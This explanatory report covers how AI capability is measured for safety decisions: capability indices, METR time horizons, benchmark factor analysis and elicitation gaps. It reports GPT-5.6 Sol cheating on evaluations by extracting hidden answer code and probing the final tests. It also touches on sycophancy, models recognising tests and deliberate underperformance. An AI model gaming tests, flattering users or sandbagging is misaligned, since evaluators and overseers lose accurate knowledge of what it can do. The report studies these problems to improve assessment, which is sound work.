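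Developers supply some of the scores themselves and may publish only their best ones. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. But it can't remove the bias for models that few outsiders have tested.

A developer can also train its models to do well on particular benchmarks, or let test questions leak into the training data. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores with others on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test used only 19 benchmarks and would miss contamination that raised scores equally in both groups.

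Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models lag behind proprietary ones. An assessor judging marginal risk might then believe that a capability was already freely available when it was not.

Finally, the formula assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and say that it is false. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four dimensions. As with the average in the virology example, a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

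Epoch partly solves this problem by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out, and a model can receive a cybersecurity score even if it has too few results for a general score. An assessor worried about a model's virology skills would still need a separate test.

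## Task length in human working time as a measure

METR's time horizons measure AI capability in the working time of skilled people. This unit is more familiar than a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where 155 means little to anyone who doesn't know which models scored 130 and 150. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need far less than two hours, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

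### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measuring the length of a task by timing people. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

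The model then attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but METR takes task difficulty from human timings instead of estimating it from the models' scores.

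The curve averages over tasks that can differ a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This variation matters when an attacker can keep trying. If every task near the horizon had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But retrying would probably not help much with the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

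### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. In terms of the formula:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing this by a slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about one fifth as long. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% therefore has an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours.

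| Success rate required | Task length for this model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | Under 4 minutes |

The slope makes a large difference. Another model with the same 12-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 4.6 hours if its slope were 1, but only 1.1 hours if its slope were 0.4. A rule that refers to a time horizon has to specify the success rate, and the right rate depends on the danger. An attacker who can check the results and try again may need only occasional success, whereas a company that leaves a model to run its security systems needs a rate close to 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

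### What the unit adds

Working time allows comparisons between models from very different periods without using two of them as reference points, and people with no knowledge of AI benchmarks can follow the results. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-2 could complete tasks that took a programmer about two seconds. The figure was 4 minutes for GPT-4, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

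Hours of human work are also easy to misread. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, because the people it times don't know the project beforehand. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do an experienced employee's daily work, even in software. Horizons in other fields may be much longer or shorter, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

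### How well human time represents difficulty

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems, and that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the second assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

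Tasks of 3 minutes and 30 minutes are thus about equally hard for AI systems. A model that has mastered 3-minute tasks needs only a little more capability to master 30-minute ones, but it needs much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to the 40 minutes that Lee gives for o1 was within this 3-to-30-minute range, so it probably represents less progress than a factor of ten suggests. The rise from 3 hours to 12 is outside the range and does not overstate progress in this way.

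Errors in the human timings are a separate concern. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, helps to show how much this could matter:

- A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
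- METR averages only successful attempts, so a person who gives up after ten hours does not make the task count as longer. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- The doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that varies with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, if METR gave its longest tasks to its fastest contractors, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would really be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

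Because measured time horizons are uncertain, a shared limit would work better as a rule about how fast horizons grow than as a fixed ceiling. If a system's measured horizon is 12 hours and the measurement could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Developers could not use that measurement to enforce a 16-hour ceiling, but they could say with more confidence whether horizons were doubling faster than before.

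### Running out of long tasks

As AI systems improve, human timings become more important and harder to get. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The hardest tasks in the test suite that METR used for most of 2026 took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could already do some of them. Because the model failed few tasks, the upper limit of its horizon was uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

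The choice of statistical analysis also affects estimates more near the top of the range. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fit that discourages extreme values, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less. That correction could account for most or all of the difference between Becker's 14.5 hours and the 12 hours that Lee reports elsewhere. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

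The obvious remedy, adding longer tasks, is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee points out that many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do a task that long.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an assessment titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and modelled an additional measure that it calls MCI. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

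At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. The full series that METR (2026) published in January had a doubling time of 196 days, which implies growth of about 3.6 times a year. The faster rate would take a 40-hour horizon to about 400 hours by November 2027, and METR would then need tasks lasting months. It would have to estimate how long most of these tasks take people rather than timing them, and errors in those estimates would directly affect the newest models' results.

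Some of the new tasks require judgement rather than an answer a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings do not convert naturally into hours, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

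### How the treatment of cheating decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

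Evaluators can count a run in which the model cheats as a failure, discard it or count it as a success. The middle column of the table shows how each choice affects the result for an invented task that a model attempts six times, solving it honestly once, failing once and cheating four times. The last column gives METR's results for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on the invented task | Sol's 50% horizon |
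|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 1 in 6 (17%) | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 1 in 2 (50%) | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 5 in 6 (83%) | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would be about a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. This upper bound is so high because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

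Each of the three rules for scoring runs in which a model cheats can misstate its capability. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which can make a model look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those runs works only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it can and can't do. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will make it look too capable. Counting cheating as success credits the model with engineering work it did not do, although finding a way around a test may be a skill that a cybersecurity assessor wants to know about.

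METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, so a safety decision based only on the time horizon would have had no reliable number to use. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

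### Benchmark tasks and real research

Even a perfect measurement would describe only tasks like METR's. Witkin lists several ways these tasks differ from real work, which METR acknowledges: they are scored automatically, they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few of them limit the resources a model can use, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

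OpenAI has data on how its agents perform in its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports these estimated success rates:

| Human time required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Length only partly explained a task's difficulty. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

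Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolates from models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the gap is growing.

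Part of the gap comes from using different people as the baseline. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be as much as ten times faster than the people METR timed. If the full factor applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33 times to about 3 times. His comparison also uses horizons predicted from an index rather than METR's own measurements of the same models. A substantial gap probably remains, since METR's own work on messy tasks also suggests a gap in the same direction.

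Real-world progress looks slow at an 80% success rate but not at 50%. Treating OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting METR's formula to them gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The doubling time is about five months, not far from the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve also becomes flatter. These figures are rough because two points determine each curve and 80% is far outside the range of the data. But they suggest that agents could be getting much better at long research tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. An assessor could miss this improvement by following only the 80% horizon, or overestimate how much work agents can do unsupervised by following only the 50% horizon.

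### Time horizons for cyber tasks

The method can also measure a single dangerous skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cyber tasks alone, so a model's results in other fields don't affect the estimate of its hacking skills. Cyber tasks are also closer to the harm that a cybersecurity threshold is meant to prevent.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, measured since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. At the newer rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold a year, about twice as much as at the older rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did significantly better than the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether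 their results were an isolated jump or the start of faster progress.

The earlier trend did not depend on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. However, the figures are based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and an attacker who paid for more computing might get further. AISI also has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and the newest models are starting to exceed what its tests can measure, so the horizons are least certain for the models whose hacking skills cause the most concern.

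## How much of capability one number captures

A separate cyber test like AISI's is worth running only if it reveals something that a general score doesn't. If models that did well in mathematics and programming always did equally well at hacking and virology, one index would be enough. Researchers have tested this by looking for patterns in large tables of benchmark scores. They usually find one dominant dimension, but it leaves out differences large enough to matter for safety.

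### How to look for a single underlying ability

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses many scores into a few combined ones. The table gives invented scores for five models on three tests, and the main combined score that PCA calculates from them.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Virology | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 35 | 25 | −2.2 |
| Q | 35 | 30 | 35 | −1.6 |
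| R | 50 | 50 | 70 | 0.6 |
| S | 65 | 70 | 50 | 1.2 |
| T | 80 | 65 | 70 | 2.0 |

The researcher first rescales the tests to have the same average and spread, so that a test with widely varying scores doesn't dominate. PCA then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model. Here the weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.57 for programming and 0.55 for virology, so the first component is close to a plain average. It captures 87% of the variation in the table. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. Here it mainly contrasts programming with virology and captures another 11%.

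Even at 87%, the first component alone can be seriously wrong about individual models. It predicts virology scores of about 56 for R and 62 for S, but R scores 70 and S scores 50, so it ranks them in the wrong order on the most dangerous of the three subjects.

A large first component also doesn't require very strong correlations between the tests. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, then

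share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If 12 tests each had a correlation of 0.675 with every other, one number would capture 70% of the variation in their scores. But the score on any one test would predict only 46% of the variation in another (0.675²).

Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, separates the variation shared by the tests from the variation peculiar to each test, and looks for the factors behind the shared part. With either method, researchers have to decide how many dimensions are real. In a common check called parallel analysis, they repeat the calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keep only the dimensions that are larger than chance would produce.

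### Evidence for one dominant dimension

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied PCA to 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. The average correlation between benchmarks for the chat models was 0.675, the value used in the example above.

The researchers then used the first component as a capability score and compared it with the same chat models' results on safety benchmarks. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer.

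| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving helpful answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could improve its results on these by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". The negative correlations are just as important. More capable models did worse on those benchmarks because they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, or knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

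Those models, such as Llama-3 70B, are now old, but newer data also have one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the first component captures 79.4% of the variation on 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Parallel analysis supported only one dimension. The sample was 96 configurations (models at particular effort settings), so some were near-duplicates.

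Part of this agreement arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two tests will usually rank a 2026 model above a 2023 one. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share of the variation that the tests had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The adjustment also removes real progress over time, but it helps with a comparison that assessors often have to make, between models released at about the same time.

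*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) partly repeated the safetywashing analysis on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using four newer benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, R-Judge's link to capability depended on the scoring method. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A label such as "safety benchmark" or "capability benchmark" may therefore apply to one way of scoring a test but not to another.

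Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, clearing safe records on R-Judge seemed to trade off against refusing to carry out harmful tasks on another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

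### Evidence for further dimensions

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the ECI. It included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half of the variation, less than in the studies above. One likely reason is that the benchmarks were more varied, covering vision, computer use and long agentic tasks as well as question answering.

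A second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The pattern fits Anthropic's public emphasis on coding agents. Two models with the same general score can therefore have different strengths, depending on what their developers chose to work on.

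Other researchers have found more dimensions. Zhu cites one analysis that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. The number depends partly on the statistical rule for keeping a factor, so Zhu also used a more practical test, predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis.

Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted it from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was similar when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, but it disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate. So the data contain some useful information beyond a single index, even though parallel analysis supported only one dimension. But the improvement is modest, which is a fair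 argument for using an index for general comparisons.

The case for several dimensions is stronger when people take the same tests. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can produce both results. The four-dimensional version of the ECI therefore includes groups of people as test-takers, from average members of the public to committees of experts. Its formula replaces the single capability with a weighted sum of four:

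score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)))

Here g is the score from guessing, the θs are a model's four abilities, the w's measure how much each ability counts on the benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-and-answer tests, based on the benchmarks that depend on each most.

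In August 2026, the best models outperformed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but were below human experts in fluid intelligence. In agentic capabilities, they were roughly at the level of a skilled generalist. A single index would hide these differences. The scientific result needs careful interpretation because the tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. For example, the best model scored 81% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, while experts scored 43%.

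The four abilities are less certain than the one-dimensional ECI. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation split between two different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new AI models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version, and most of that gain came from the added dimensions rather than the assumptions. But some of it may have come from including people, whose strengths differ from those of AI models far more than AI models' strengths differ from one another.

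### Profiles based on what tasks demand

All of these methods infer abilities from the pattern of scores, so the results depend on which models and tests are in the data. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) starts from the tasks instead. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a version in 2026.

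ADeLe describes what a task demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, using written criteria with examples.

The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models on them. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2, and its higher level on the third scale does not make up for that.

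Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to use a question's ratings to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | A language model trained on the question text |
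|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The accuracy of predictions from the ADeLe ratings fell to 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A model's average score can't predict which questions the model will answer correctly, because the score gives every question the same chance of success.

The profiles also varied in plausible ways. Larger models had more knowledge, while training in step-by-step reasoning mostly improved logic, mathematics and the ability to pick out relevant information. A distilled model could therefore reason well but have relatively little knowledge. An assessor judging whether a small model could help with a laboratory procedure would want to know about both its reasoning and its knowledge.

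In a later essay, the ADeLe Team argues that one-dimensional measures such as the ECI have less explanatory and predictive power. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because its main comparisons were with programs that read the question text, not with a general index. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the dimensions predicted almost as well as the full set. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and few of the tasks involved acting in an environment, so the results provide little evidence about current agents.

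### Predicting results on dangerous skills

Safety assessors need to know how well a general score predicts results in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Ren and colleagues studied biology and cybersecurity, along with chemistry, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyber attacks. Across 26 chat models, the correlation between general capability and hazardous knowledge was 0.88 in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity.

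These correlations are high, but they concern knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A model could answer questions about software flaws without being able to exploit one. The four-dimensional ECI supports this distinction, because it separates scientific knowledge from agentic capabilities, and the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry depend mostly on scientific knowledge.

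Ho and colleagues found that capability scores closely match METR's time horizons, which is indirect evidence that a general score predicts AI research ability. But it might predict performance on METR's mostly well-defined software tasks much better than the ability to choose a promising research question.

The wide range of models in each study also inflates the correlations. Ren and colleagues included everything from a model with half a billion parameters to the strongest open-weight models of early 2024, and almost any test would rank the smallest model below the strongest ones. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its data, but warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to agree more because they include a wider range of models. Some of its pairs had as few as five models in common.

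An assessor usually compares a few recent models that are close together. If capability varies a quarter as much in this group as it did in the study, and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation would be

r′ = 0.25r / √(1 − r² + (0.25r)²)

A correlation of 0.88 across the whole sample would fall to 0.42 within the group. The general score would explain about 18% of the variation in hazardous knowledge within the group, compared with 77% across the whole sample. The score is still as accurate for each model, but the models in the group are closer together, so the same errors are larger relative to the differences between them.

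In Zhu's results, predictions from the average of the other benchmarks were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose a developer predicted a model's virology score with the same accuracy, and the prediction was half a standard deviation below the safety limit. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the model would still have about a 15% chance of being over the limit. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would need a margin of 1.1 standard deviations. Running the virology test would usually be easier than defending such a wide margin.

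### How far open-weight models lag behind

The gap between open-weight models and the best proprietary ones is a useful case because it affects judgements of marginal risk. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about 4 months behind in general capability, while AISI estimates that they are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

Measuring the gap in months makes these estimates easier to compare because it avoids converting index points into cyber time horizons. Researchers only need an ordinal scale to find when an open-weight model first matched an older proprietary one. The same number of months can still represent very different gaps in ability. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 4 months is just under 5 points on the ECI. If cyber horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best proprietary models can complete tasks about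 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

The estimates overlap, so open-weight models may not be further behind in hacking than in general. Using one figure for the other is still risky. An assessor who relied on the general estimate would expect a hacking skill that first appeared in January to be freely available by May, but it might not be until August. Between May and August, the assessor could wrongly conclude that another proprietary model with this skill added little risk.

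### Why past correlations may not hold for a specialised model

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs success on very different tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same under either explanation.

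The deep and contingent explanations for the correlation between capabilities have different implications for a model built for one purpose. If the deep explanation is right, a developer would struggle to make a model excellent at virology without also making it better at mathematics and programming, so a general index would give some warning of the danger. If the contingent explanation is right, the correlation results from what companies have chosen to sell, and a developer who spent the whole budget on virology could get a dangerous model with an unremarkable index score.

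Epoch AI regards the second component in its data as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, because they would need less of this data if skills transferred easily. However, developers might buy this data and still get a lot of transfer. The truth probably lies between the two explanations and may vary by skill. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, so extreme specialisation is at least possible for AI systems in general.

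Correlations can also break down once people use a score as a limit. Suppose developers agreed not to release any model with a first component above 1.0 in the invented table. Model T scores 2.0. If its developer trained it on less mathematics and its mathematics score fell from 80 to 40, its first component would fall to 0.9. T would then be under the limit with a virology score of 70, while S would be over it with a score of 50. Nobody had a reason to build a model like the new T before the agreement, so past data would contain few examples of one.

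Factor analysis also misses skills that no model has yet. As the ADeLe Team points out, it detects an ability only if some models in the sample have more of it than others. If every current model fails at a certain step in making a weapon, scores on that step don't vary, so it can't appear as a separate dimension. The first model to master the step might gain only a little on a general index, because no existing benchmark would register the change.

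## Why measured capability can miss what a system can do

Even when a benchmark covers a skill, the score records only what a model did under particular test conditions. With better tools or prompts, the model might have done more:

measured score = capability − gap

The gap between measured capability and what a system can do differs between models, because a harness or prompting style that suits one model may work badly for another. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests two models and requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks.

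| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 55% | 50% |
| Gap | 3 points | 15 points |
| Capability | 58% | 65% |

K is stronger than J and is over the threshold for safeguards, but the measured scores rank J higher and place both models below the threshold.

If both models instead had a gap of 12 points, the developer would rank them correctly but miss that both were over the threshold, at 67% and 62%. Equal gaps preserve the ranking, but the developer needs to estimate their size to tell whether a model is over the threshold. In the original example, adding a safety margin of 10 points would lead the developer to apply the safeguards to K, but also to J, which doesn't need them.

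### Weak elicitation

The elicitation gap is what researchers call the part of the gap that better elicitation would close. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a large one. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar puzzle games function. OpenAI then tripled its scores by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense long conversations instead of losing parts of them. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but a change this large is hard to dismiss.

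Small losses can also compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) calculates that if nine test settings each independently preserve 95% of a model's performance, the model keeps only 63% overall. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. In the paper's example, nine downgrades reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, from 80.8% to a hypothetical 9.9%. Only three of the downgrades come from direct measurements on the benchmark, and those also involve a change to an older model, so the example shows how losses multiply rather than how large they usually are.

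### One model under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

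A larger computing budget does not explain the difference, since the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the other about $26,000. More reasoning does not explain it either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Astra led Sol by 55 points when both used the Standard harness. Many news reports gave a lead of 92 points because they compared Sol's 7.8% on that harness with Astra's 99.9% on a different one. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

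Which of Astra's scores is more useful depends on the decision. The higher score is better for judging whether Astra has reached a capability threshold, because it is closer to what the model can do. OpenAI's July test used its Responses API, the interface through which outside developers use its models, so a determined user could probably get a similar benefit. For comparisons between companies, the Standard harness at least gives every model the same software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers can't use the adapter. But the same software can hold back one model more than another, so the Standard harness ranking could still be wrong.

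### Saturated tests and refusals

When a system reaches a benchmark's maximum score, the benchmark cannot show how much more the system can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and a much stronger successor would get the same score. ExploitGym, another security benchmark, can still separate strong models. Astra scored 42.4% on it and Sol scored 30.3%, according to OpenAI figures relayed by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

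Refusals can lower a model's score even when the model is able to do the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran four models ten times each on a long virology problem and counted every refusal as a score of 0. Under that rule, a model that earns 80% whenever it answers but refuses four times in ten would average 48%, which understates what a persistent user could get from it. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

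### Models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose

A model may be able to tell that it is being tested. This alone need not lower its capability score, because the model may try just as hard anyway. It is a more immediate problem for tests of propensity. For example, Astra attacked none of OpenAI's decoy targets, but this is reassuring only to the extent that Astra did not recognise them as decoys.

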